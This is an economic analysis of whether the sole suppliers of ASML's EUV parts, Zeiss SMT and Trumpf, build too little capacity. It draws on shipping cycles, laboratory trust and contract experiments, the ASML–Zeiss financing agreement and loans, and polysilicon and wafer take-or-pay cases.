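The best evidence that firms do not generally build too little comes from shipping. Greenwood and Hanson (2015), in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, studied dry bulk carriers, which transport goods such as coal, ore and grain. When freight rates are high, second-hand ships become expensive and owners order many new ones, but the returns that follow are reliably low. This pattern suggests that owners misjudge booms.

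Like EUV optics, ships last for decades and take time to build, and demand for them rises and falls sharply, yet shipowners build too many. Durable assets and volatile demand therefore don't by themselves make an industry under-invest, so the cycle Zeiss faces isn't enough to show that it is building too little.

Greenwood and Hanson attribute the mistake to two habits. Owners expect a boom in demand to last longer than it does, and they partly overlook that their competitors are ordering ships too. An invented example shows how much the second habit can matter. Suppose there is room for 20 more ships, and ten identical owners each order the number they think will bring the total to 20. If each expects the others to order only half as many as they really will, each orders about 3.6 ships, and the fleet grows by about 36. With two owners making the same mistake, it would grow by about 27,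 and with one owner by 20.

Zeiss and Trumpf are sole suppliers with no competitors to overlook, so this cause of over-investment doesn't apply to them. They could also be less tempted than shipowners to build in a boom, because nobody would buy their surplus EUV capacity, whereas a shipowner can sell a surplus ship, if at a poor price.

The other habit could affect a monopolist as much as any other firm. Managers who have seen orders rise for three years may assume they will keep rising. If Zeiss's managers reason this way, they will build too much late in a boom and too little after a slump, even though a plant started then would open in time for the next boom. The timing of Zeiss's groundbreaking in 2022 would fit this pattern, but it would also fit a sensible response to a shortage.

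Over-investment by chipmakers can also lead Zeiss to over-invest. Several chipmakers compete to supply AI companies, and each may underestimate how much capacity the others are adding. Their combined orders would then exceed what the market can absorb, and ASML would pass the excess on to its suppliers. In such a boom, a supplier that discounts its customers' forecasts may be the only firm in the chain correcting for this mistake, so it isn't necessarily under-investing.

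Even so, a little optimism at a sole supplier would benefit the supply chain as a whole. Suppose the supplier that gets 20 per set of optics in the earlier example is too optimistic and builds capacity for 125 sets instead of 110. Its expected profit falls from 850 to about 828, while the buyer's rises from 2,925 to about 3,116. Shipping has no comparable offsetting gain, because an owner who orders one ship too many in a crowded market mostly reduces other owners' earnings.

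### Trust between strangers

An experiment can separate distrust from slow production or bad luck, which is hard to do with data from real firms. In *Trust in Forecast Information Sharing*, Özer, Zheng and Chen (2011) had people play a supplier and a manufacturer. The manufacturer received private information about demand and sent the supplier a forecast, which it could inflate without penalty. The supplier then decided how much capacity to build.

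According to standard theory, the supplier should ignore the forecast. People in the laboratory did better than the theory predicts, cooperating even when they could not build a reputation and their contract set only a simple price. Their trust was partial rather than all or nothing.

A little honesty among buyers can be enough to make a supplier build. In the earlier forecasting example, the supplier ignored a forecast of 80 percent because buyers with only a 10 percent chance of demand would send it too. If one in four of those buyers reported the true 10 percent instead, a forecast of 80 percent would raise the supplier's estimate from 45 percent to 50 percent, just enough for it to build.

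A supplier must trust buyers much more to build expensive capacity. If a unit of capacity cost the supplier 14 instead of 10, it would need a 70 percent chance of demand and would build only if at least five in six buyers with weak prospects were honest. Goodwill may therefore persuade a supplier to order some extra parts early, but not to commit to specialised machinery it might never use.

The experiment and the order records seem to conflict. Strangers in a laboratory trusted each other to some extent, while a chipmaker's long-standing supplier largely ignored the chipmaker's forecasts. One likely reason is that the supplier had seen the chipmaker cancel nearly a third of its soft orders. Another is that a person who lies in an experiment does so alone and deliberately, while a large company can inflate a forecast without anyone feeling dishonest. The planner may add a safety margin, the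 factory manager may add another, and the buyer then passes the total to the supplier.

When a machine needs parts from several sole suppliers, the supplier that builds the least capacity limits output. Suppose ASML forecasts 110 machines. If Zeiss trims the forecast by 10 percent and builds for 99, and Trumpf trims it by 30 percent and builds for 77, ASML can make only 77 machines and Zeiss has unused capacity for 22 sets of optics. In laboratory experiments on this problem, the bottleneck got worse with more suppliers because participants reacted differently to the same forecast. A buyer that exaggerated its forecast could ease the bottleneck by raising every supplier's capacity, and this sometimes left the suppliers better off too.

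The participants in most such experiments are students, who have never run a factory. Choi, Özer and Zheng (2016), in *Trust among Executives*, instead gave a forecasting task to executives with an average of 17 years of work experience, more than half of them in top management posts. These participants were more realistic, but they still risked less than they would in business, because they would not have to justify an empty factory to a supervisory board if they trusted the wrong person.

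### Contracts in the laboratory

*Can contracts solve the hold-up problem?* (Hoppe and Schmitz, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment that bears on whether a contract can get a supplier to invest despite the risk of hold-up. The experiment had 960 participants and studied investments that directly benefit the other side, as a supplier's new capacity benefits its customer. Some pairs could sign an option contract, which gives one side the right to trade later on terms agreed in advance.

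People invested significantly more with an option contract than with none, although in theory such a contract is useless here if the two sides can renegotiate it after the investment. The economists Oliver Hart and John Moore argue that a contract shapes what each side considers fair, which may explain the result. A customer that has agreed to a price may feel bound by it, or may expect the supplier to resent a demand for a lower price.

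In *Contracts and Capacity Investment in Supply Chains*, Davis and Leider (2018) studied capacity more directly. Suppliers and buyers exchanged offers on contract terms, and the supplier chose how much capacity to build. Option contracts and service-level agreements, in which the supplier commits to a standard of supply, raised investment the most. But the bargainers focused on the price per unit and tended to settle near the midpoint between the supplier's production cost and the buyer's selling price. They paid less attention to the other terms, including those that matter most for capacity.

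A price that looks fair can still leave a shortage. In the earlier example, a supplier that gets half of the joint earnings but pays for all the capacity builds enough for 120 sets, 20 fewer than would be best for the two firms together. To close the gap, the firms would have to bargain over who pays for idle capacity, which is a less natural topic than price.

Professional negotiators have lawyers and months to prepare, so they should do better than laboratory participants, but they might still fall into the same habit. A purchasing manager can easily compare a price with last year's and report a reduction as a success, while nobody gets much credit for negotiating a clause about a slump that may never come.

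### From single orders to whole plants

All these decisions are smaller and quicker than the one facing Zeiss. A gas company can drill and complete a well in weeks, and the equipment suppliers typically had about five months to deliver a machine, while Zeiss's last large project at Oberkochen took four years to reach its first move-in. An EUV hall like the one Trumpf planned in 2015 costs as much as about 15 gas wells or 50 of the machines in the order records, and Trumpf can't build a small part of it first and decide on the rest later.

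The size of the decision could change behaviour in either direction. A board will study a new plant much more carefully than a production manager studies one soft order, so simple mistakes should be rarer. It can also negotiate special terms that nobody would negotiate for a single machine. But it can't average out its errors. A supplier that starts 100 machines early will lose money on some and gain on others, while one that opens a plant in the wrong year may face the consequences for a decade.

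The chipmaker's forecasts in the order records reached about two years ahead, which is too short to guide a decision on a new building. The evidence on soft orders therefore applies better to later steps at Zeiss, such as ordering measuring machines or hiring and training people for a finished hall.

Across quite different settings, uncertainty made firms wait, free cancellation made suppliers cautious, and binding terms led people to invest more. The direction of these effects carries over best to lithography. Their sizes don't carry over, so ASML can't use a study of $1.4 million machines to work out how large a guarantee would bring a plant forward by a year.

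A statistical study of the subsuppliers themselves is hardly possible because there are too few expansions to compare. Terwiesch and colleagues had data on 3,031 orders, while Zeiss has begun two major expansions at Oberkochen in about a decade. The terms on which ASML shared the cost and risk are a better guide to why Zeiss chose the size and timing of those expansions.

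## Contract evidence: how ASML finances Zeiss and who carries the risk

ASML already does much of what contract theory recommends. It gives Zeiss SMT interest-free loans for plant, pays in advance for materials, supports its cash flow in bad years and owns 24.9 percent of its holding company. But ASML has made no public promise to buy a minimum quantity of optics, and Zeiss SMT has to repay the loans even if the plant stands idle.

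ASML and Zeiss set the terms in a framework agreement that they signed in September 2021 and restated in May 2025. ASML summarises the agreement in its 2025 accounts, and filed the 2021 version with the US Securities and Exchange Commission after blacking out most of the figures and formulas.

### Joint decisions on capacity

A steering committee of three people from each firm, at least two of them board members, decides the main questions every quarter. Both firms have to agree on Zeiss SMT's long-term lithography capacity and on any investment above a certain size. If Zeiss SMT turns down a capacity request mainly because it can't or won't pay for it, ASML has to offer funding when asked, but Zeiss SMT is free to reject the offer. Each firm then names one committee member, and the two have three months to find a solution. If they fail, the firms drop the request. Neither firm can take the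 other to arbitration just for withholding its agreement. ASML blacked out the last step for large investments that remain in dispute.

Zeiss SMT can therefore refuse a capacity request even if ASML offers the money. A refusal wouldn't prove that Zeiss SMT wanted to keep optics scarce, because ASML's support is normally a loan and Zeiss SMT would still lose money on an idle plant. ASML can also refuse, and if it blocked a project it considered too large, the customer rather than the supplier would be limiting capacity. The committee's minutes would show whether either company has refused, but they are not public.

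If the assumptions behind an agreed project change significantly, the firms continue it for three months while they look for a solution, and then the committee has to agree again. In a slump, either firm could use this rule to reopen the decision on a half-built hall.

If Zeiss SMT refuses, ASML can't turn to another supplier. The agreement bars ASML from making illuminators, projection optics or collectors itself or having another firm make them, even after the agreement ends, though the redacted text that follows may contain exceptions. Zeiss SMT therefore has even less reason to fear a second supplier than the technical difficulty alone would suggest.

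The agreement also deals with unreliable forecasts and padded costs. Every year the committee discusses ASML's business plan, including the investments and returns each firm can expect from it. Managers review demand and capacity every quarter. Each firm's auditors check certain financial data for the other, and either firm can order an extra audit once a year. Zeiss SMT therefore knows much more about its customer than the equipment suppliers in the order studies knew about theirs. But ASML can only pass on what chipmakers tell it, and they may be exaggerating.

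### Prices and cash support

The price that ASML pays for optics is set by a formula that depends on how ASML's and Zeiss's lithography businesses perform each year. This should reduce the risk of hold-up, because ASML can't simply insist on a lower price once a plant exists. If a new plant cuts into Zeiss SMT's profit, the formula may raise the price to make up part of the loss. ASML blacked out the formula, so the size of that part is unknown.

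The formula probably protects Zeiss SMT best when Zeiss SMT alone is in trouble. If it adjusted the price so that both firms earned the same profit margin, for example, ASML would pay more when Zeiss SMT's costs rose in a good year for ASML. But in a slump like that of 2009, when ASML made an operating loss, there would be no profit to share, and the formula would do little for a supplier with unused capacity.

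ASML also makes prepayments. For newer products, it advances Zeiss SMT the money for materials, but not for plant, in up to four instalments, at about the time Zeiss SMT has to pay its own suppliers. This is meant to keep making a set of optics roughly cash-neutral for Zeiss SMT.

Another clause sets a minimum for Zeiss SMT's yearly free cash flow from lithography, the cash left after running costs and investment. If Zeiss SMT would fall short, and certain criteria are met, ASML makes up the difference by paying early for later deliveries. This is in effect a loan, which keeps Zeiss SMT from running out of cash and might spare it from stopping construction halfway, but doesn't make up for lost sales.

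At the end of 2025, ASML's advance payments to Zeiss SMT stood at €1,191.9 million, down from €1,415.7 million a year earlier. About €331 million of that dated from before the 2021 agreement.

Zeiss SMT also extends credit to ASML. ASML owed Zeiss SMT and its sister companies €1,085.8 million in unpaid bills, about three months' purchases, and had another €123 million of costs still to pay. ASML's loans and advance payments came to €3.1 billion, so its net financing of Zeiss SMT was about €1.9 billion.

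### Interest-free loans

ASML has to help finance the lithography plant that Zeiss SMT owns if Zeiss SMT asks and its investment over two years is above a threshold. The threshold makes the loans more useful for speeding up expansion, because Zeiss SMT has to fund a basic level of investment itself and ASML's money goes to projects beyond that.

The May 2025 restatement made the terms more generous.

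| | Terms of 2021 | Terms since May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.01 to 1 percent a year | None |
| Length | 10 years | 7 or 15 years expected |
| First repayment | After 3 years | After 3 years |
| Repayments | Equal yearly amounts | Quarterly, varying with Zeiss SMT's revenue within limits |
| Guarantor | Carl Zeiss AG | Carl Zeiss AG |

ASML also began to offer Zeiss SMT one-year loans, likewise interest-free, to help it meet its supply obligations. ASML lent €169 million in June 2025, got the money back in November, and lent another €212.5 million the same month.

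At the end of 2025 Zeiss SMT had four loans to repay.

| Loan | Amount to repay, € million | Discount, € million |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | 839.1 | None |
| September 2024 | 610.0 | 68.0 |
| July 2025 | 444.0 | 110.8 |
| November 2025 (one year) | 212.5 | 4.8 |

The loans add up to about €2.1 billion, but ASML values them in its accounts at €1,907.5 million. The difference is the discount, which ASML records because later repayments without interest are worth less today than their face value. (It books the discounts as part of its advance payments to Zeiss SMT, so about €184 million of the €1,191.9 million is really cheap credit.)

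The discount on each loan measures ASML's subsidy, and for the July 2025 loan it is €110.8 million on €444 million, or 25 percent, at an interest rate of 3.3 percent. That fits the 15-year version of the loan, since the discount on the 7-year version would be only about 15 percent. The subsidy has grown over time. The 2021 loan has no discount because ASML treats its contractual interest rate as the effective one. The 2024 loan, agreed before the restatement, has a discount of 11 percent.

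A subsidy worth 25 percent of a plant's cost may not be enough to make a supplier build early if the supplier can also get it later. In the earlier plant example, building now was worth 12 and waiting a year was worth 32.7. Suppose an interest-free loan covers the whole cost of 100 and is worth 25 to the supplier. If the loan is available only this year, building now is worth 37, more than the 32.7 from waiting, so the supplier builds. But ASML's commitment has no end date. If the same loan will be available next year, waiting is worth 46.4, and the supplier waits.

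ASML could get more for its money by charging normal interest and forgiving part of the loan in a slump. This would work like the guarantee in the earlier example, which made building now as good as waiting at an average cost of 20.7, compared with 25 for the interest-free loan. ASML could even make this a standing offer, because a supplier that waits and builds only in a boom would never benefit from the forgiveness. But forgiving the loan would cost ASML the most in a slump, when its own profits are low, which may be why it prefers to give up interest.

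Linking repayments to revenue is a small step in this direction. After the three-year grace period, repayments on the 15-year loan of €444 million come to about €37 million a year. If Zeiss SMT's revenue halved for two years and its repayments fell in step, it could postpone €37 million. That is less than 1 percent of what ASML buys from Zeiss SMT and its sister companies in a year, and the limits on how far repayments can vary might reduce the amount further.

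One clause in the 2021 agreement could even make a bust worse for Zeiss SMT. If Zeiss SMT writes down the value of plant that it financed with a loan, it has to repay ASML's share early. A firm writes down a plant when it no longer expects the plant to earn back its book value, so the repayment would come due at a bad time. ASML blacked out the formula for its share and doesn't mention the clause in its summary of the 2025 terms.

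The loans also give Zeiss SMT better reason to believe ASML's forecasts, at least when the forecasts would lead to plant that ASML has to finance. In the earlier forecasting example, a buyer with weak prospects and a 24.9 percent stake in the supplier still gained about 1 by bluffing. If the buyer also has to lend the supplier the cost of 10 without interest, which costs it 2.5, it loses about 0.9 by bluffing.

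### No public promise to buy

ASML doesn't mention a purchase guarantee in describing its relations with Zeiss SMT in its 2025 accounts or its alliance with Zeiss in its annual report for 2009. The legible text of the 2021 agreement doesn't include one either, but the appendices are entirely blacked out and could contain one.

ASML's total purchase obligations are a better check, because the company has to disclose unconditional obligations even when it doesn't count them as debt. At the end of 2025, its purchase obligations to all suppliers came to €12.7 billion, including work on its own buildings.

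| Payment due in | € billion |
|---|---|
| 2026 | 9.6 |
| 2027 | 1.7 |
| 2028 | 1.0 |
| 2029 and later | 0.4 |

Even if every obligation from 2029 onwards were to Zeiss SMT, they would cover little more than a month of purchases at the 2025 rate of €4.4 billion a year. These figures are almost certainly too small to include a take-or-pay contract for a fixed amount of optics over the life of a new hall. ASML could have made a vaguer promise that doesn't appear in them, such as to give Zeiss SMT all its orders, but that wouldn't help Zeiss SMT if there were no orders.

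Most of the obligations are also not entirely firm, because ASML's usual terms let it delay or cancel deliveries up to a date set in each purchase agreement. ASML says it needs this flexibility because the industry is cyclical. Its suppliers are in a similar position to the one ASML was in before it asked chipmakers for large down payments.

The slump of 2008–09 shows what can happen to Zeiss without a purchase guarantee. ASML's purchases from Zeiss equalled about 40 percent of its cost of sales in 2007 and 26 percent in 2009. Combined with ASML's sales and gross margins, these shares imply that the purchases fell by two thirds, from roughly €890 million to €300 million. Although ASML described "sharing risks and rewards" as one of its principles for dealing with suppliers at the time, its purchases from Zeiss fell further than its own sales, which dropped by 58 percent. ASML may have been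 using up lenses it had in stock, and its sales also included service and used machines.

The present agreement would cushion such a fall better because of its cash-flow minimum and slower repayments. But if sales fell by two-thirds from the 2025 level, Zeiss SMT and its sister companies would lose nearly €3 billion of sales a year, and none of the published terms would replace those sales.

### Who carries which risk

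ASML bears part of any loss at Zeiss SMT through its stake in the holding company. It agreed to buy the stake for €1 billion in 2016, as *ASML buys billion-euro stake in Zeiss subsidiary* (2016) reported, and promised another €760 million over six years for High-NA optics, with €220 million for research and €540 million for plant and other supply chain investments. ASML was thus willing to pay for some capacity almost ten years before chipmakers used High-NA machines in volume, at least for a technology its own future depended on.

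ASML valued its stake in Zeiss SMT at €822.6 million on its books at the end of 2025, which is not an estimate of what the stake would sell for. The stake gives ASML a share of the profits and losses but not control, and ASML notes that its voting rights and economic interest differ. If an idle hall costs Zeiss SMT €100 million, ASML bears about €25 million as part-owner and perhaps more through the price formula. Carl Zeiss AG bears the rest.

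| Risk | Who bears it | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Idle plant | Mostly Carl Zeiss AG, and ASML through its stake | The price formula may shift more of the loss to ASML |
| Late repayment | ASML, on loans under the 2025 terms | Repayments can vary only within set limits |
| Financing cost | ASML, which charges no interest | Zeiss SMT funds investment below the threshold itself |
| Renegotiation | Both firms | They have to go on trading even if the agreement ends |
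| Default by Zeiss SMT | Carl Zeiss AG, as guarantor | ASML loses money on the loans only if Carl Zeiss AG can't pay either |

The guarantee affects Zeiss's willingness to build because it makes Carl Zeiss AG's medical and industrial businesses back the debt too. If ASML lent to Zeiss SMT alone, Carl Zeiss AG could lose at most its investment in the subsidiary. The loans outstanding at the end of 2025 equal about 22 percent of the group's equity. Management already worries about depending too much on chips, and each new loan adds to that dependence.

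Either firm can end the agreement for any reason with about one year's notice, down from three years in 2009. They then have six months to negotiate a new one. If that fails, the chairmen of the two supervisory boards each appoint someone to work one out. Whatever the outcome, Zeiss SMT must keep supplying existing products and ASML must keep buying them, on "fair commercial conditions" that the two firms would still have to agree on. ASML blacked out most of the rules for settling accounts after a termination.

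So the supply of optics is secure, but their price can still be renegotiated. Zeiss SMT may need four years to build a hall and 15 to repay the loan for it, while ASML could reopen the price formula within a year. ASML could therefore push for lower prices after Zeiss SMT has committed to the investment (a hold-up), although Zeiss SMT could demand better terms just as easily.

The published changes from the May 2025 renegotiation, the only recent one whose results are public, favoured Zeiss SMT. ASML gave up interest, accepted repayments that vary with revenue and offered short-term loans. It hasn't said what it got in return. ASML may have wanted more plant than Zeiss SMT was willing to build on the old terms, which would suggest that those terms hadn't removed Zeiss SMT's reluctance. Or Zeiss SMT may have bargained well when ASML needed more from it.

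### What chipmakers promise ASML

ASML could promise Zeiss SMT more if chipmakers promised more to ASML. Chipmakers already commit themselves in part by making large down payments to ASML. An EUV machine costs about $200 million, according to KSL. If the down payment were 10 percent (ASML hasn't published the rate), 110 machines would bring in $2.2 billion, about the total Zeiss SMT owes ASML in loans. Chipmakers could therefore pay for a lot of optics capacity with a small part of what they spend on machines.

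But the down payments go to ASML, which has not announced any rule for sharing them with suppliers. If a customer cancels and ASML keeps the money, Zeiss SMT would have no direct claim to it, but might benefit through the price formula because the money would improve ASML's results.

The commitments also end too early to support a new building, because ASML isn't accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. Chipmakers don't seem to be the obstacle, since Shilov (2026), in *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, described customers as eager to secure orders for 2030. ASML is turning away commitments that it could use to justify more plant at Zeiss SMT, and customers who are eager to pay in 2026 may be less eager if AI spending falls.

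ASML can reasonably refuse because it does not want to commit all its machines to the first customers. Waiting may also suit ASML because it expects to raise prices in 2027 and 2028 and would not want to fix the price of a 2030 machine too soon. It could meet both concerns by selling reservations for additional capacity rather than for particular machines. Every chipmaker could buy a share on the same terms, ASML could set machine prices later, and it could pass the fees on to Zeiss SMT to cover the risk of an idle plant. But chipmakers might pay less for such a reservation than for a firm place in the queue, and smaller ones might not be able to afford it.

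Chipmakers have shared ASML's risks before. Under a co-investment programme mentioned in ASML's 2012 annual report, Intel, TSMC and Samsung bought shares in ASML and agreed to help pay for its research, including work on EUV. The programme shows that rival chipmakers can jointly finance a supplier they all need. But research benefits all of them, while each machine from a new plant can go to only one customer, so they would find it harder to agree on who should pay for the plant.

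### No similar arrangement with Trumpf

There is no public sign that ASML finances Trumpf the way it finances Zeiss SMT. When ASML gave Trumpf a supplier award in October 2025 for its new EUV laser, Trumpf didn't mention a loan, a prepayment or a stake.

ASML's accounts rule out a large loan to Trumpf. At the end of 2025 ASML had €1,919.9 million in outstanding loans, all but €12.4 million of it to Zeiss SMT. That €12.4 million would not have paid for a fifth of the EUV buildings that Trumpf planned in 2015. ASML also doesn't list Trumpf among the companies in which it holds a significant stake. The accounts don't rule out advance payments for lasers, because ASML doesn't break down such payments for suppliers in which it has no stake.

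Suppliers can also join a scheme in which a third party pays ASML's bills before they are due. ASML had €326.5 million of bills in the scheme at the end of 2025, and it hasn't said whether Trumpf takes part. Early payment makes it easier for suppliers to buy materials, but it doesn't help them once orders have stopped.

Trumpf may not want more support from ASML, because its owners want to stay independent. But without an ASML stake, a subsidised loan or a shared price formula, ASML would lose less by giving Trumpf an inflated forecast, and Trumpf would bear more of the cost of an idle production hall. If only one of the two suppliers, Zeiss or Trumpf, has this kind of support, the other could become the bottleneck.

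### Whether the loans led Zeiss to build

Zeiss's expansion closely followed ASML's financing. The firms signed the framework agreement and the first loan in September 2021, and Zeiss broke ground at Oberkochen eight months later. By September 2024, when the firms signed the next loan, Zeiss had drawn €912 million of the €1 billion available under the first. By the end of 2025 it had borrowed nearly €2 billion for plant, more than half of it under the 2024 and 2025 agreements. It borrowed all of this before ASML forecast in October 2026 that demand would exceed supply for two years, so the investment wasn't just a response to the latest surge in orders.

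The timing doesn't prove the loans caused the expansion. The chip shortage of 2021 gave ASML a reason to lend and Zeiss a reason to build, and Zeiss might have built just as much with its own money or a bank loan. With Carl Zeiss AG's balance sheet behind it, Zeiss SMT could probably have borrowed elsewhere at a moderate interest rate. ASML added the subsidy, and if that had little effect on Zeiss's decision to build, the loans mostly moved profit from ASML to Zeiss SMT.

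A lack of money at ASML didn't limit the expansion either. ASML had €12.9 billion of cash at the end of 2025, about 29 times the July loan, so it could have paid for a much larger plant if the two firms had agreed on one. They may have thought that demand wouldn't justify a larger plant or that Zeiss SMT couldn't find the people to run it, or they may have failed to agree on who would bear the loss if it stood empty.

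Measuring the effect of the loans would require a similar supplier that faced the same demand without them. Trumpf comes closest, since it also sells EUV parts to ASML and has no known financing from ASML. In 2024/25, when Zeiss SMT was borrowing heavily to build, Trumpf cut its investment by more than half. This contrast is only weak evidence that the loans mattered, because Trumpf was also in a slump, in both EUV and machine tools, and would probably have cut back even if offered an interest-free loan.

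## Case histories: purchase commitments and prepayments in other industries

ASML lends Zeiss SMT money to add capacity but has not publicly promised to buy the output. Buyers in other industries have made such promises, often with a deposit, to persuade wary suppliers to build. Makers of raw silicon for solar panels and of silicon wafers for chips expanded on these terms during a boom, then had to run their new plants or leave them idle in a weak market. The contracts helped get plants built in both industries, but when demand fell short, they protected some suppliers much better than others.

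### Take-or-pay contracts for polysilicon

Polysilicon is purified silicon, the raw material for most solar panels and, in a purer grade, for chips. When the solar market grew rapidly in the mid-2000s, panel makers wanted a secure supply, and Hemlock Semiconductor, a Michigan producer, signed long-term contracts with several of them. One customer was a subsidiary of the German company SolarWorld. Its contract terms became public because the two firms went to court, and Judge Gilman's 2017 opinion in *Hemlock Semiconductor v. SolarWorld Industries Sachsen* describes them in detail.

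The subsidiary signed four contracts with Hemlock, the first in 2005 and the last running to the end of 2019. The contracts fixed a price and a yearly quantity, which the subsidiary had to pay for whether or not it took delivery. If it failed to pay, Hemlock could end the contracts and demand the full amount for the remaining years. The subsidiary also paid large sums in advance, which Hemlock deducted from later bills. SolarWorld's side acknowledged that this money was meant to help fund Hemlock's expansion.

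Hemlock then began an expansion of its American plants costing more than $4 billion. This presumably included a new site in Clarksville, Tennessee, announced in December 2008. The State of Tennessee's *Bredesen, Kisber Announce Hemlock Semiconductor Coming to Clarksville* (2008) put the investment there at $1.2 billion to $2.5 billion, potentially the largest in the state's history.

From 2009 the Chinese government subsidised its own polysilicon producers, and the market price eventually fell below the price in Hemlock's contracts. The United States put duties on Chinese solar products in 2012, and China responded with tariffs on American polysilicon, which shut Hemlock out of the largest market, according to pv magazine's *Appeals court upholds SolarWorld’s $800 million debt to Hemlock* (2017).

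Hemlock had almost finished its Clarksville plant when it decided in 2013 not to open it, AP's *Hemlock permanently closing $1.2B plant in Tenn* reported. It abandoned the plant for good in December 2014. The plant could have made 10,000 tonnes a year, according to pv magazine's *Hemlock to close Tennessee polysilicon site* (2014). Hemlock's majority owner was Dow Corning, and Corning's *2014 Annual Report* shows a $465 million loss on Corning's share of the plant alone.

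The market for solar panels was still growing in 2014, but Chinese producers had taken over much of the supply. The danger for Zeiss and Trumpf is that demand itself will disappear, since they don't have to worry about a subsidised rival making the same parts within a few years.

It is also unclear how much of the plant producers built because of the contracts. In the early years the market price was far above the contract price, so a producer without contracts would have had good reason to expand too.

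### A judgment Hemlock could hardly collect

In 2011 Hemlock agreed to temporarily lower the price it charged SolarWorld's subsidiary. When the reduction lapsed in 2012, the subsidiary refused to pay the old price, and Hemlock sued in March 2013. The subsidiary argued that China's subsidies had made the contract impracticable. The judges disagreed, because companies fix a price so that it will hold when the market moves. They added that the subsidiary could have asked for a clause allowing the price to be renegotiated if the market fell sharply. Hemlock won $793 million, of which $585 million was for the rest of the contract and most of the remainder was interest.

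The appeals court upheld this in August 2017, more than four years after Hemlock sued. By then SolarWorld had been through insolvency. In *Hemlock customer SolarWorld Industries Sachsen also insolvent*, Bernreuter Research expected Hemlock to recover little of the money, if any.

Hemlock had also given up revenue for this protection. An expert it hired estimated that SolarWorld's subsidiary saved $509 million between 2006 and 2012 by paying the contract price instead of the market price. In return, Hemlock was promised $585 million in the bad years, which the buyer could no longer pay. The two figures are only roughly comparable, since the advance payments were worth something to Hemlock and its own expert made the estimate. But a supplier that accepts a low fixed price in a boom in return for protection in a bust should consider whether the buyer will still be able to pay.

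Kyocera, a Japanese panel maker with nearly identical contracts, challenged the take-or-pay clause itself. It argued that having to pay the full price for nothing was a penalty, which courts don't enforce. The trial court rejected the argument, but Thapar (2018), in *Hemlock Semiconductor Corp. v. Kyocera Corp*, writing for the same appeals court, found it plausible enough to go forward. If Kyocera paid without taking delivery, Hemlock would get the full price without the cost of making the polysilicon, so it would earn more than if both sides had carried out the contract. (In the SolarWorld case, Hemlock's lost profit was about $379 million, a third less than the $585 million.) Kyocera also had no right to collect later what it had already paid for.

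Thapar also doubted that the clause was there to cover construction costs, because Kyocera had advanced Hemlock money for construction, to be credited against later purchases. In lawful take-or-pay contracts, the seller often bears those costs, and the guarantee compensates it for that risk. This is a problem for anyone who wants to combine prepayments with a purchase guarantee, since a buyer that has helped to pay for a plant can argue that it shouldn't have to pay again because the plant is idle.

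The two firms later settled, according to Bernreuter Research's *News on litigation*. The ruling applied Michigan law and dealt only with whether Kyocera's claim could proceed. Still, a contract for optics could avoid the problem fairly easily. For each set the buyer doesn't take, it could owe the cost of the idle capacity instead of the full price, and it could have the right to take the set later. In the earlier invented example, the buyer would owe 10 per set instead of 20.

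SolarWorld's subsidiary also argued that EU antitrust law forbids a contract of five years or more that makes a buyer get over 80 percent of its supply from one seller, unless the seller has less than 15 percent of the market. The American judges declined to examine market shares in a dispute over an unpaid bill. European judges might be more willing to, and Zeiss SMT has the whole market for EUV optics.

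### What Wacker kept

Wacker, a German producer, did better out of its contracts in the same bust. In 2014 it booked €206.3 million of income from advance payments it kept and damages it received when it ended or restructured contracts with polysilicon customers. That was 38 percent of the polysilicon division's earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation, and it helped the group beat its profit forecast by a wide margin, according to Wacker's *Comparing Actual with Forecast Performance*.

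Wacker did not say how much of the €206.3 million came from damages and how much from retained advance payments. The difference matters because a supplier has to collect damages but already has the advance payments. If the customer abandons the contract, the supplier keeps those payments and no longer owes the polysilicon. The retained payments brought Wacker no new cash in 2014, because it had received the money earlier, when it could spend it on plant.

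The division invested €3.0 billion from 2008 to 2014, and the payments and damages Wacker booked in 2014 equaled about 7 percent of that. Wacker may have kept other deposits in other years, but ordinary sales paid for far more of the expansion. The division earned €3.6 billion before interest, taxes and depreciation over the same period, about two thirds of it by the end of 2011.

Most of the division's 2014 investment went into its new plant in Charleston, Tennessee. The $2.5 billion plant was still struggling against Chinese competition in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Trump's bid to shield chip supply chain could backfire in Tennessee* (2026). Wacker had cut jobs there the year before, and an analyst at the consultancy Wood Mackenzie did not expect new American tariffs to raise demand for the plant's product. Deposits from the 2000s can't help a plant that opened in the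 mid-2010s and needs customers for decades.

Hemlock was better protected by 2026 because its owner, Corning, was making solar wafers in the United States and buying Hemlock's solar-grade polysilicon for them. Corning won't take Hemlock to court, as an outside buyer might, but it still has to sell the wafers.

### Wafer makers after the shortage of 2021

Silicon wafers are a closer comparison with lithography because the customers are chipmakers. Wafers were scarce in 2021, so manufacturers could set terms. Sumco of Japan had five-year contracts with fixed prices and quantities, according to SVMI's *Japanese silicon wafer maker Sumco plans $2bn expansion*. Its chief executive, Mayuki Hashimoto, said the company was sold out until 2026, and it issued 128 billion yen ($1.14 billion) of new shares to pay for more capacity, according to Reuters' *Japan's SUMCO to raise $1.1 billion from new shares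 to expand*. The contracts presumably made the shares easier to sell, but the shareholders took on much of the risk.

GlobalWafers of Taiwan got more of the money from its customers. It usually asked for 20 to 30 percent of an order's value in advance, according to Taipei Times (2021), and by June 2021 it had received about NT$19 billion against orders of more than NT$100 billion ($3.6 billion).

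Demand for most non-AI chips then turned out much weaker than the buyers had expected. In Sumco's *Q2 2025 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Hashimoto said that customers still respected the contract prices and, at least at first, had kept buying the agreed quantities. They ended up with far more wafers than they needed. Chip production was rising again by then, but chipmakers were using up their wafer stocks, so Sumco's sales hardly grew. Hashimoto suspected that customers felt this "wasn't how things were supposed to work out".

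Even when buyers honour a purchase commitment, it may only move a glut into their warehouses. If ASML had to keep buying a fixed number of optics sets during a slump, it would store the surplus and order less in the recovery. Zeiss would benefit from being paid sooner, but its own slump would come later and might last longer.

Sumco later allowed customers some flexibility on volumes. An unsigned Korean compilation of earnings calls, *웨이퍼 3사(SUMCO, Shin-Etsu, GlobalWafers) LTA 만기 및 가격 협상 타임라인* (2026), quotes Sumco's finance chief, Shinichi Kubozoe, as saying in 2026 that the agreements had kept prices steady but were less effective on volumes because of this flexibility. Hashimoto had said in November 2025 that the contracts would now run until 2027 or 2028.

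A delay of this kind costs a supplier much less than a default. If a customer agreed to pay 100 a year for five years but instead spreads the same total evenly over seven, the payments lose about 8 percent of their present value at an interest rate of 10 percent. This assumes that the customer eventually buys everything it committed to, and that the supplier can borrow to cover the shortfall in the meantime.

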